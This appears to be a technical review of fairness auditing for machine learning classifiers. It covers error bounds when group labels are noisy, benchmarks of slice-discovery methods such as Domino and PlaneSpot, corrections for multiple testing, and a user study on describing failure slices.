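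Their experiment on census data gave less extreme results. The true gap between men and women was 11.5 points, and they estimated it with seven predictors of sex. A support vector machine with 83.8% accuracy gave an estimate of 20.5 points. The closest estimate, 12.0 points, came from the least accurate predictor, a logistic regression with 82.7% accuracy that used marital status, occupation and family relationship.

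### How large the hidden gap could be

Instead of assuming random mistakes, one can ask how large the true gap could be if the mistakes fell in the worst possible places. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, do this for equalized odds. Let $A$ be the true group and $\hat{A}$ the predicted one, both 0 or 1, and define

$$U_i=\Pr(\hat{A}=i,\,A\neq i),\qquad \Delta U=U_0-U_1,$$

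$$\hat{r}_{i,j}=\Pr(\hat{A}=i,\,Y=j),\qquad \hat{\alpha}_{i,j}=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid\hat{A}=i,\,Y=j).$$

The true gap in true positive rates is then at most

$$\max\{|B_1+C_{0,1}|,\ |B_1-C_{1,1}|\},$$

where

$$B_j=\frac{\hat{r}_{1,j}\,\hat{\alpha}_{1,j}}{m_{1,j}}-\frac{\hat{r}_{0,j}\,\hat{\alpha}_{0,j}}{m_{0,j}},\qquad C_{i,j}=\frac{U_i}{m_{1,j}}+\frac{U_i}{m_{0,j}}.$$

Here $m_{1,j}=\hat{r}_{1,j}+\Delta U$ and $m_{0,j}=\hat{r}_{0,j}-\Delta U$. If all the group predictor's mistakes fell on people with outcome $j$, these would be the shares of people who belong to each true group and have that outcome. Replacing $j=1$ with $j=0$ gives the bound for false positive rates. The result requires $U_i/\hat{r}_{i,j}\le\hat{\alpha}_{i,j}\le 1-U_i/\hat{r}_{i,j}$, which holds if the group predictor is accurate enough. A user who knows $U_0$ and $U_1$ can check this condition.

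For example, suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 250 in each predicted group would repay. The bank accepts 200 of the 250 in both groups, so the measured gap is zero. However, the predictor puts 10 people from each true group in the wrong predicted group. In the worst case, all 20 would repay, and the bank rejected the 10 from one group and accepted the 10 from the other. Correcting the labels lowers the first group's acceptance rate to 190/250, or 76%, and raises the second's to 210/250, or 84%. The true gap can therefore be 8 points even when the predictor is 98% accurate and the measured gap is zero.

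The bound is much looser when the favourable outcome is rare. If only 50 people in each predicted group would repay and the bank accepts 40 of them, the same 20 mistakes could hide a gap of 40 percentage points. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where most diseases affect only a small share of patients.

Zhu and colleagues also give a bound for proxy mistakes that aren't random. It adds a second term for the dependence between those mistakes and the classifier's predictions. The original term grows with the true gap and is zero when there is no gap. The new term grows with the average prediction rate, so it can be large even for a perfectly fair classifier.

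Sometimes the auditor knows the groups but has to predict another variable needed for the comparison. For example, an auditor of a pneumothorax classifier might want to compare men and women among patients with chest drains, using records that list sex but not drains. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (Prost, Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. If the drain predictor has a precision and recall of at least $1-\gamma$ in both sexes, the measured gap in the classifier's rate of positive predictions is off by at most $2\gamma$. At 90% precision and recall, this bound is 20 percentage points, which is probably too large an error for an audit.

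Errors in the two sexes may partly cancel out, however, and Prost and colleagues have a tighter bound that takes this into account:

$$2\min(\gamma,\gamma_1,\gamma_2)+\varepsilon_2(2\gamma+\gamma_1)+\varepsilon_1\gamma_1.$$

Here $\gamma_1$ is the largest difference between precision and recall within one sex, and $\gamma_2$ is the largest difference in either measure between the sexes. The number $\varepsilon_1$ compares the classifier's positive rates on false alarms and on missed drains, and $\varepsilon_2$ measures how far the classifier's pattern of positive rates differs between the sexes, apart from a constant shift. With $\gamma=0.1$, $\gamma_1=\gamma_2=0.02$ and $\varepsilon_1=\varepsilon_2=0.1$, the bound falls from 20 points to 6.4. Prost and colleagues warn that the result doesn't apply to noise in the group label, where the sources of error are harder to separate.

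Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, consider two criteria for classifiers that output a probability $f(X)$. Multiaccuracy requires that the predictions be neither too high nor too low on average in any of a set of groups. If $g$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the violation is

$$\text{AE}(f,g)=\big|\mathbb{E}[g\,(f(X)-Y)]\big|.$$

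Multicalibration is stricter. It averages the size of this error over the different values of $f(X)$, so predictions that are too high for some members can't make up for predictions that are too low for others. For a proxy $\hat{g}$ with error rate $\text{err}(\hat{g})$ and a classifier with mean squared error MSE, Bharti and colleagues prove that

$$\text{AE}(f,g)\le\text{AE}(f,\hat{g})+\min\Big(\text{err}(\hat{g}),\sqrt{\text{MSE}\cdot\text{err}(\hat{g})}\Big),$$

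and the same margin applies to multicalibration. With an error rate of 4% and an MSE of 0.16, the margin is 0.04. If the MSE is only 0.01, the margin falls to 0.02, because a very accurate classifier can't be badly wrong about many people.

These guarantees are weak for small groups, because AE multiplies a group's average error by its share of the population. For a group that makes up 5% of people, an AE of 0.04 allows the predictions to be off by 80 percentage points on average. A proxy that never flagged anyone as a member of this group would have an error rate of only 5%.

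### Correcting a classifier with imperfect groups

If the mistakes are random, post-processing with wrong labels still helps. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, study the method of Hardt and colleagues when some labels are wrong during development but correct when the classifier is used. They make two assumptions:

- Given the true outcome and the true group, the classifier's answer is independent of the recorded group.
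- For each outcome, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups add up to at most one, and neither share is 100%.

Under these assumptions, the gap never grows. If one measures $p$ and $q$ among people with true outcome $y$, their bound becomes

$$\text{gap after correction}\le(2-p_y-q_y)\times\text{gap before}.$$

With $p_y=0.6$, $q_y=0.95$ and a gap of 20 points, at most 9 points remain after correction, the same 9 that the auditor couldn't see. The wrong labels make the classifier look fairer than it is, so the method changes it less, which usually also means a smaller loss of accuracy.

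The guarantee can fail if the wrong labels depend on the classifier's errors. In a counterexample by Awasthi and colleagues, the classifier accepts 65% of the qualified people in one group and 60% in the other. Of the qualified people it rejects in the first group, 15% are labeled as members of the second, and all other labels are correct. With 1,000 qualified people per group, about 52 rejected people are counted in the wrong group, so the acceptance rates appear to be 68.6% and 57.0%. To close this apparent gap, post-processing withdraws 17% of the acceptances in the first group. That group's true rate drops to 54%, which takes it from 5 points above the second group to 6 points below. In an experiment on census data, restricting the wrong labels to misclassified people increased the gap sharply even at moderate noise.

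The consequences can be much worse when a detector has selected the group for its errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, if the two classes are the same size and have equally many errors, the true and false positive rates among the 100 flagged examples are both 50%. Flipping or randomising answers cannot make these rates differ, so equalized odds requires the true positive rate to equal the false positive rate among the other 900 examples as well. This "correction" reduces the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 50%, even though the original classifier treated no real group unfairly.

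Worst-case bounds lead to a different correction. The bound on equalized odds is smallest when

$$B_j=\tfrac12\,(C_{1,j}-C_{0,j}).$$

This means equal rates in both predicted groups only if $U_0=U_1$. In one of Bharti and colleagues' simulations, the group predictor was wrong 4% of the time, always in the same direction. Equalising the rates between predicted groups increased the worst-case gap in false positive rates.

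Bharti and colleagues also tested their method on chest X-rays, using a predictor of sex that was wrong 2.3% of the time. The method lowered the worst-case gap in true positive rates from about 10 points to 6. Ordinary post-processing left a smaller true gap, but they point out that nobody could know this without the true labels. Their method therefore offers a better guarantee than ordinary post-processing, though the true gap may be larger.

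Many training methods minimise the loss while keeping the gap between groups below a tolerance $\tau$. Lamy and colleagues show that if the wrong labels are random, replacing $\tau$ with $(p+q-1)\tau$ is enough to correct for them. For example, with $p=0.6$ and $q=0.95$, one would keep the true gap below 5 points by training for a measured gap below 2.75 points.

The assumption that label errors are random is safest when someone adds the errors on purpose. A data owner can flip group labels at random to protect privacy and publish the flipping rate. Lamy and colleagues show that differential privacy, a formal limit on what data reveal about one person, requires a rate of at least $1/(e^{\epsilon}+1)$, or 27% for $\epsilon=1$. Users of the data can calculate $p$ and $q$ from the published rate and the group sizes.

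Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, extend this approach to several groups and to fairness criteria based on ratios. They assume a known noise matrix $H$, where $H_{ij}$ is the probability that a member of group $i$ carries label $j$, and every group keeps its correct label more than half the time. For demographic parity, let $\hat{u}$ list the shares of people who carry each label and receive a favourable decision, and let $\hat{w}$ list the shares who carry each label at all. The estimated rate in true group $i$ is

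$$\Gamma_i=\frac{\big[(H^{\top})^{-1}\hat{u}\big]_i}{\big[(H^{\top})^{-1}\hat{w}\big]_i}.$$

Suppose a bank accepts 60 of 200 people in one group and 480 of 800 in another, but 20% of the first group and 10% of the second carry the wrong label. The recorded acceptance rates are then 96/240 (40%) and 444/760 (58%). Inverting the matrix recovers the true rates of 30% and 60%. Celis and colleagues train a classifier to keep the lowest $\Gamma_i$ at or above a chosen fraction of the highest. They prove that with enough data, this classifier is very likely to be nearly as accurate as the best fair classifier and nearly as fair as required.

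The inversion also magnifies sampling error. In this example, it can multiply errors in the counts by up to 1.4. If only 55% of each group were labeled correctly, the factor could reach 10.

### What a user without true labels cannot compute

The guarantees require different information about the true groups:

| Result | Required information or assumption |
|---|---|
| Attenuation formula and adjusted tolerance | $p$ and $q$; random mistakes |
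| Worst-case bound for equalized odds | $U_0$ and $U_1$ |
| Bound for noisy covariates | True groups; the covariate's precision and recall in each group |
| Bounds for multiaccuracy and multicalibration | Error rate of every proxy |
| Guarantee for post-processing | Random mistakes, within a limit; true groups when the classifier is used |
| Training with a noise matrix | $H$; random mistakes |

A user who has class labels but no group labels can compute the size of each slice and the classifier's error rates in it, but these numbers don't determine any of the quantities in the table. Even concluding that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one requires the mistakes in group assignment to be random. Newer auditing methods don't necessarily help. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), which certifies violations while limiting the risk of false alarms, leaves missing group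 labels to future research.

An error rate may not have a clear meaning for an unsupervised detector, because no one has specified which group it should find. A slice of waterbird photographs might have a precision of 40% for birds on land and 90% for photographs taken at dusk. The bounds for proxies assume that someone has already chosen the group.

Zhu and colleagues' method can work without true group labels. It needs three proxies that carry some information about the group and make independent errors, given the true group and the classifier's prediction. With two groups, the proxies can give eight combinations of answers for each prediction, and the frequencies of these combinations provide seven independent equations. The equations have seven unknowns, which are one group's share and two error rates for each proxy. Solving them gives the information needed to correct the measured gap,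 even when the proxies are only 69% accurate.

Three detectors that all look for errors would probably violate the independence condition, because they would tend to flag the same misclassified examples regardless of group. The method could then treat the misclassified examples as the hidden group and report very precise figures for its share and error rates.

A small sample with true group labels can resolve much of this, provided that someone has decided which group to check. Labelling 100 random members of a slice gives $p$ with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and a second sample from outside the slice gives $q$. In the earlier case with 1,000 examples, the flagged set would have the same mix of groups as the rest, so $p+q$ would be about one and random mistakes would produce almost no measured gap. The 44 points must then come from how the detector selected its examples.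 If the sample also includes true outcomes, it can be used to estimate the gap directly. Awasthi and colleagues use the proxy only to choose which people to label. This required far fewer labels in their experiments than other approaches, and it requires no assumption about the proxy's mistakes.

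## Tests with planted groups: misses and false alarms

Researchers can measure a detector's precision and recall if they plant the group themselves. They build a dataset or a classifier with a known weak group, hide the group labels, run the detector and compare the slices it returns with the planted group. The results depend heavily on what they plant and how they score the comparison.

### Domino's benchmark

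Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a classifier and at least one planted group. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They defined the groups with existing annotations, so that every group was something a person could recognise, and planted them in three ways:

- Rare groups made up only 1% to 10% of their class.
- Correlation groups came from linking the class to another attribute, much as pneumothorax goes with chest drains. The correlation ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.
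- Noisy-label groups had wrong labels for 1% to 30% of their members.

In some settings, Eyuboglu and colleagues used networks they had trained on these data, provided that accuracy was at least 10 points lower in the planted group. A trained network may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a detector that found one of those would appear to be wrong. They therefore added simulated classifiers, whose errors outside the planted group are random.

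The tests use precision-at-10, the share of a slice's ten best-fitting test images that belong to the planted group. Each planted group gets the score of its best-matching slice. Domino identified 12 percentage points more of the planted groups than earlier detectors did, but still only 36%.

Results depended heavily on the kind of group. On rare and noisy-label groups in photographs, Domino's average precision-at-10 was 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method with the same embeddings. On correlation groups, Domino lost to a baseline that sorts images into the cells of the confusion matrix. On Waterbirds, for example, the cell of waterbirds mistaken for landbirds is an obvious place to look for waterbirds on land. This loss matters because most debiasing methods target correlation groups.

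With trained networks, embeddings from outside models such as CLIP beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points on photographs. The difference was much smaller on correlation groups, presumably because a classifier that relies on the background has to represent it.

Domino's descriptions were correct about as often as its slices. On photographs, Domino ranked the group's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of group, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%.

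### Counting false discoveries

A benchmark that only checks whether some slice matches the planted group can't be used to count false alarms. Counting them requires knowing every group on which the classifier fails. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) generated their own images so that they would know these groups. The images contain simple shapes that vary in size, colour, texture and position, and the classifier's task is to detect whether a square is present. Each planted group is defined by a combination of five to seven such features. In training, every image from a planted group has the wrong label, so the network learns to get exactly those images wrong. Its accuracy was about 99% outside the planted groups and close to zero inside them.

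Plumb and colleagues built 100 such classifiers, each with one to three planted groups, and let every detector return up to ten slices. A slice belongs to a planted group if at least 80% of its members come from that group. A detector has discovered a group if the slices belonging to that group together cover at least 80% of the group's members. The false discovery rate is the share of slices that belong to no planted group.

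They then repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large collection with annotated objects, where a planted group might be "elephants with people". They lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task is harder.

| Detector | Discovery, drawn images | False discovery, drawn images | Discovery, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
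| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The best detector missed about half of the groups planted in photographs, despite the easier thresholds. Domino overtook Spotlight on these images, partly because CLIP's embeddings suit photographs better than drawings of squares.

The false discovery rates are probably lower than they would be in a real audit. Plumb and colleagues left out every classifier on which the detector had discovered nothing, and for the others they counted only as many of the top slices as the discoveries required. The planted groups were also unusually easy to find, because the classifiers were almost always wrong inside them and almost always right outside them. By contrast, the network of Sagawa and colleagues still got 60% of its worst Waterbirds group right. There is no false discovery rate for photographs, because a network trained on real pictures may have weak groups that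 nobody has listed.

Many failures came from merging planted groups. A slice drawn half from one group and half from another matches neither, so it counts as two misses and a false discovery, even though the classifier is wrong on practically every image in it. Such a false discovery can still be a real group of failures, because the classifier would do just as badly on fresh data from the merged slice. But a person looking at the slice would find it hard to say what its images have in common.

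All four detectors found a smaller share of the groups when a classifier had more of them. All but Spotlight did worse on groups defined by more features, which are also rarer. Groups defined by where the square sits in the picture were hard for every detector.

Plumb and colleagues also tuned the detectors' settings on 20 extra classifiers with known groups, which real users don't have. Two settings of Spotlight performed nearly equally on average but differed clearly in whether they found broad or narrow groups, so there may be no single setting that finds every group.

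Zhang and colleagues, who developed DIM, tested detectors on classes with five subgroups each (aquatic mammals, for example, include beavers and whales). They scored how closely the directions each detector found in the embedding space matched those of the true subgroups, with 100 as a perfect match. Domino scored 12 and DIM 23. DIM scored 22 when they replaced the classifier's signals with information about the true subgroups, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the method or the embeddings rather than the missing labels.

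### What the scores leave out

In the most recent comparison, Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE against five other methods on four datasets, each with two planted groups. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MetaShift, where most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors, and MNIST-Sum, where the task is to add two handwritten digits. In MNIST-Sum, one pair of digits is rare, and another is nearly always red.

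They report precision-at-10 and a second score, matched group frequency. The name suggests that it measures how much of the true group the detector caught, but the formula divides the overlap by the size of the slice:

$$\frac{|\text{slice}\cap\text{true group}|}{|\text{slice}|}.$$

This score is the detector's precision for the whole slice, so neither it nor precision-at-10 measures recall. The table gives both as percentages, precision-at-10 first, for a concept bottleneck model whose two parts were trained one after the other.

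| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 11 / 3 | 17 / 13 | 21 / 16 | 5 / 8 |
| Spotlight | 5 / 4 | 0 / 9 | 20 / 10 | 5 / 1 |
| GEORGE | 22 / 13 | 49 / 17 | 83 / 69 | 17 / 9 |
| HiBug2 | 20 / 25 | 55 / 51 | 60 / 49 | 50 / 56 |
| Domino | 72 / 17 | 63 / 45 | 70 / 51 | 44 / 20 |
| CB-SLICE | 78 / 70 | 92 / 66 | 82 / 76 | 95 / 90 |

CB-SLICE does best in nearly every comparison. However, Domino, PlaneSpot and CB-SLICE each did best in a test designed by its own developers.

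The top ten images in a slice may reveal little about the rest. On Waterbirds with an ordinary network, Domino's precision-at-10 was 53%, but only 5% of the whole slice belonged to the planted group. A person looking at the first ten images would see a clear pattern, but if the slice were used as a pseudo-group, almost all of its images would come from outside the planted group.

Domino's low precision comes partly from the small number of slices it used. Konforti and colleagues chose the number by how well separated the clusters were, which gave Domino four slices instead of its usual 25. With 3,696 validation images, the average slice held 924. Only 44 of the images show waterbirds on land, so even if an average slice had contained all of them, they would have made up only about 5% of it.

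CB-SLICE has the opposite advantage, because it clusters only misclassified images. Going by the accuracies and group sizes that Konforti and colleagues report, the model made about 115 mistakes on the Waterbirds validation images, including about 23 on waterbirds on land and 28 on landbirds on water. Sorting these mistakes at random into ten piles, the number of slices that CB-SLICE used, would give about 40% on both scores, because each pile would hold only 11 or 12 images and both scores use the pile that best matches each group. A matched group frequency of 40% is more than twice Domino's 17%. CB-SLICE's 78% and 70% are still well above chance.

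CB-SLICE's recall is limited because its slices contain only images that the model misclassified. By the same figures, all the slices together can include at most 52% of the waterbirds on land and 18% of the landbirds on water. Such low recall matters a lot for debiasing, though little for diagnosis.

Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that matched group frequency may favour many small slices, and they consider this desirable because a broad group can contain several distinct failures. That preference is reasonable for debugging, but the metric matches each true group to its best slice, so it doesn't penalize a detector for slices that match no group. With ten slices and two planted groups, at least eight slices go unscored unless someone inspects them by hand.

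### Two artefacts in chest X-rays

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* describes a test that is closer to a real audit, where the auditor has labels for one attribute but not for the one that matters most. The researchers trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added two artefacts to the images, a set of bright vertical lines that they treated as a recorded attribute and a hospital tag in the bottom left corner that they treated as hidden.

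Each artefact appeared with probability $p$ on X-rays with an enlarged heart and $1-p$ on the others, independently of the other artefact. The experiments used bias levels of $p=0.6$, $0.7$ and $0.8$. At 0.8, the tag was on 80% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and 20% of those without. In the test images, each artefact appeared half the time, whatever the diagnosis.

Comparing X-rays with and without the lines showed an accuracy gap that grew with the bias level, but it did not show the much larger gaps that the tag caused. For example, suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the images without a tag and 50% of those with one, and the lines make no difference. Half the images with lines and half of those without have a tag, so accuracy is 70% in both sets.

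The researchers then ran the version of Domino that works without class labels, with 15 slices and no information about either artefact. The slices that consisted mostly of one artefact group had accuracies close to that group's true accuracy, so Domino recovered the hidden accuracy gap. At a bias level of 0.7, one slice matched none of the planted groups in either its members or its accuracy. The researchers attribute such slices to unknown factors in the underlying real X-rays, which may be right, but the planted labels can't be used to check it.

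They also varied $\gamma$, the weight on the classifier's predictions. As $\gamma$ rose, the accuracy gap between the best and worst slices grew first, and the slices became less pure only later. They chose $\gamma=10$, just before purity dropped sharply. An auditor who doesn't know the artefacts can see the gap but not the purity with respect to them, and judging by the gap alone, would have reason to raise $\gamma$ further.

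Slices can differ widely in accuracy without a hidden group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a classifier is right for 90% of the sick patients and 90% of the healthy ones. It labels 180 patients sick, of whom 90 are, and 820 healthy, of whom 810 are. If a high $\gamma$ makes the slices follow the predictions, one slice has an accuracy of 50% and the other 98.8%. This gap of 49 points would also appear in fresh data, although it reflects only how rare the disease is.

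Something similar may have happened in the same study's experiment on skin lesions, where the researchers used $\gamma=50$. The worst slice had an accuracy of 5% and contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, so the classifier must have classified at least 680 benign lesions as malignant. These lesions may share a visual property that causes the errors, or they may share little more than the wrong prediction. In the experiment with planted artefacts, the researchers could rule out the second possibility for the purer slices by comparing them with the true groups.

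### False alarms when there is nothing to find

Planted groups mainly test for misses. Running a detector on data with no weak group tests for false alarms. Holstege and colleagues did this for HBAC, the clustering method from their Dutch audit. They simulated 1,000 observations with two features in five clusters of equal size, and repeated this 1,000 times. In one scenario, the bias metric had the same average in every cluster, so every reported difference was a false alarm. In the other, the average rose across the clusters in equal steps from −1 to 1.

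Even in the first scenario, the differences were substantial on the data that HBAC had clustered, but they disappeared on data it had not seen. Since k-means ignores the bias metric, the false differences probably come mostly from picking out the most extreme cluster afterwards. A detector like Domino, which uses errors to form its slices, is more likely to find false differences by chance. Plumb and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a classifier is right on 90% of the pictures of zebras with people, but a detector returns only the other 10%, which makes it seem that the classifier always fails on such pictures.

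Sample splitting solves this problem by reserving part of the data for testing, as in the Dutch audit. The reserved part must also not be used to choose the detector's settings, or the test is no longer independent. In the second scenario, splitting made HBAC only slightly less likely to detect the real differences.

Testing several clusters raises the chance of a false alarm. At a significance level of 5%, five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Holstege and colleagues found a false alarm rate far above 5% when they applied no correction. The Bonferroni correction, which kept the rate at or below 5%, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with five clusters each is tested at 1%.

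Correcting for multiple tests lowers power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Suppose accuracy is 90% in general and 80% in a slice with 100 test images. By a normal approximation, a single test detects the gap about 85% of the time. A Bonferroni correction lowers this to 71% with five slices and 57% with 25. Returning more slices to avoid missing a group therefore makes each one harder to confirm.

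Even with both safeguards, a test can give the wrong answer if its null hypothesis doesn't fit the bias metric. Holstege and colleagues simulated true labels that were unrelated to the features and trained a logistic regression on them. The model's predictions still depended on the features, because it had fitted some of the noise. Average predictions therefore differed between clusters, and the differences were often significant in a t-test.

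A permutation test compares the observed difference in the bias metric with the differences that would arise if features and labels were unrelated. It shuffles the true labels many times, 1,000 in these simulations, and records the size of the difference each time. Using this test removed the excess false alarms. The ordinary test was much less prone to false alarms when the bias metric was accuracy.

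A permutation test suits an auditor who wants to ignore differences that would appear even if the features had nothing to do with the outcome. The ordinary test may be better for checking demographic parity, because people in one cluster do receive fewer favourable decisions, even if the classifier only picked up noise.

Holstege and colleagues point out that these simulations are simple. The simulations don't cover nonlinear relationships between the clusters and the metric, or data with many features and few observations, as is usual with image embeddings.

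### Newer ways to control errors

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. An auditor who plans to follow up every flagged slice may prefer to limit the share of false alarms among them, and will then miss fewer real groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. One sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

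$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and flags the groups with the $k$ smallest values. For five slices with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60 and $\alpha=0.05$, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure flags three slices, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

The paper proves that the procedure controls the false flagging rate for a given list of groups, if no group is vanishingly small and the reference value for the comparison is known in advance. Slices count as a given list only if the auditor fixes them before looking at the test data, so the procedure doesn't replace sample splitting. The procedure also needs valid p-values. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* applies it to 26 separate groups among 1,000 simulated observations, but two of the scores the paper compares there have no guarantee of error control.

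*SubROC* (2025) searches combinations of recorded features for weak groups in one part of the data and tests those groups on the other part. It compares each group with 1,000 random subsets of the test data that have the same size and class balance, so a group does not look weak just because it is small or contains an unusual number of sick patients. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which is stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg and remains valid when tests depend on one another, as they do when groups overlap. In the example with five slices, this correction would flag only one.

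Sample splitting requires no assumptions about the detector, but it leaves less data for both the search and the test. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) notes the same tradeoff in finding groups of patients who respond differently to a treatment.

Unlabelled data can make up for some of the loss. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, consider an auditor who knows everyone's group but has true outcomes for only a few people. They use these few to estimate how the outcome depends on the classifier's score and other variables, then fill in the missing outcomes. In two medical audits this cut the variance of the estimated gaps by about half, as much as doubling the number of labelled cases would. The method assumes that the labelled people are a random sample. It doesn't search for groups, but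 an auditor could apply it to slices that a detector has already chosen using other data.

Small slices remain hard to test. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. For the other groups, it reports the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, because a non-significant result from a test with little power is not evidence that the model works well for a group. With 50 test images in a slice and an overall accuracy of 90%, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 13 points. If the auditor tests 25 slices and applies a Bonferroni correction, the gap has to be about 18 points for the same chance of detection. Auditors who find no significant slice should therefore report how large a gap they could have missed.

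## User study: whether people name the right group

An auditor has to describe a slice in words before acting on it. Collecting more photographs of the right kind, or warning users about a weakness, requires a description such as "stop signs in snow". Tests with planted groups usually skip this step because they compare the slice itself with the known group.

In 2023, Nari Johnson and colleagues tested whether people name the right group in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained an image network to recognise 91 kinds of object in the COCO photographs, without planting any errors. Then they ran Domino and PlaneSpot on test photographs of five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each photograph contained the object being tested, so every error meant the network had missed it. For each object, they took four slices from each detector and four sets of random errors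 as a baseline, making 60 slices in total.

Fifteen computer science students each described 12 slices, and each slice went to three students. For each slice, a student looked at the top 20 photographs, with the network's misses outlined in red, but didn't know which method had produced the slice. The student described one group on which the network did badly, selected the photographs that matched the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. The instructions asked for a single group because students in a pilot had often joined two with "or".

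### Testing 180 descriptions

Johnson and colleagues checked each description in three steps:

1. They used CLIP to rank the test photographs of the object by similarity to the description.
2. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really matched.
3. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs most similar to a plain prompt such as "a photo of broccoli".

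A description counted as correct if the classifier's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on photographs that matched it. Of the 180 descriptions, 44 were left out because fewer than 15 matching photographs were found. Only nine of the 44 came from the baseline, so the detectors seem to have led students to rarer groups, which are harder to check.

Of the remaining 136 descriptions, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, the baseline. Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Domino had the highest rate even though the same four researchers had developed PlaneSpot.

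The percentages depend a lot on the comparison set. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first, and the network recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 top-ranked photographs but only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues used the top-ranked photographs for comparison because CLIP had also chosen the photographs for each description, so both sets should contain more clear, typical views. They also tried comparing with all photographs of the object. In a third version, they ranked photographs by how much better each fitted the description than the object's name alone, and again compared them with all photographs of the object.

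| Slices from | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photographs | Correct, third version | Matching photographs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% | 8.8 |

The order of the three methods stays the same, and Domino beats the baseline significantly every time. The share of correct descriptions is much less certain.

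The verdict on a single description is also noisy. If a description has 15 matching photographs, and the network's true accuracy is 70% on the group and 80% on the comparison set, the true gap is 10 points. The estimated gap has a standard error of about 12 points, so the description would still pass the 20-point test about one time in five.

The check also reused the test photographs that the detectors had run on. A slice's own errors could therefore turn up again among the photographs that seemed to confirm its description, which would make too many descriptions look correct.

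### Coherence and correctness

Students found the detectors' slices easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions matched more of the photographs. But among the descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the number of matching photographs had almost no relation to whether the description was correct (rank correlation 0.06) or to the size of the accuracy gap (0.08). Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. Earlier researchers had often treated coherent slices as a sign that a detector works.

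The study had only about 85 descriptions, so it could have missed a true correlation of up to roughly 0.3. Even if the correlation were that large, coherence would be a poor substitute for testing the description.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the detectors tend to pick out the failures within a group, as in Plumb and colleagues' case of zebras with people. This can mislead a viewer. Suppose a network finds the giraffe in 830 of 1,000 photographs, including 164 of the 200 that also show zebras. A detector returns 20 of the photographs with zebras, and the network missed the giraffe in 16 of them. Anyone looking at this slice would write "giraffes with zebras". That description fits all 20 photographs, on which accuracy is only 20%, but accuracy across the whole group is 82%, just one point below the overall 83%.

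The reverse can also happen. Suppose only nine photographs in another slice show giraffes behind trees, and the full collection has 150 giraffes behind trees, of which the network finds 60. "Giraffes behind trees" describes less than half of the slice, but the network's accuracy on that group is 40%.

Testing the slice on fresh data, as Holstege and colleagues did in their Dutch audit, wouldn't necessarily reveal that its description is wrong. A person might describe a slice as "giraffes with zebras" when the network fails on them only at dusk. A detector that assigns new photographs by their features would keep finding those failures, so the slice would pass the test even though the description is too broad. An auditor therefore needs to test the description separately.

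### Three people, one slice

All three students described the same group for only 25% of the detectors' slices. For example, they all wrote some version of "broccoli on pizza" for one PlaneSpot slice. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

The disagreement is probably greater than these figures indicate, because Johnson and colleagues counted a pair of descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they meant the same thing. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 120 pairs.

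People can describe the same slice differently and all be right, since one slice can contain several groups on which the classifier does poorly. An audit team could collect descriptions from several people and test each one, correcting for multiple tests.

The study had only 15 participants, all students who knew machine learning, and the photographs showed things that anyone can recognise. Radiologists might see more in a slice of X-rays than the students saw in a slice of giraffes, or they might disagree with each other as often as the students did. The significance tests also appear to treat the descriptions as independent, although each student wrote 12 and three students described each slice, so the p-values are probably too low.

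Showing only the top 20 photographs may have made the task unnecessarily hard. Several students wanted to see more examples, and one wanted to retrieve other photographs to check how good a description was. According to *VISLIX* (2025), AdaVision already retrieves images that match a written description so that users can test the description repeatedly, and VISLIX itself combines slices with searches in ordinary language.

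### Gathering every example that fits

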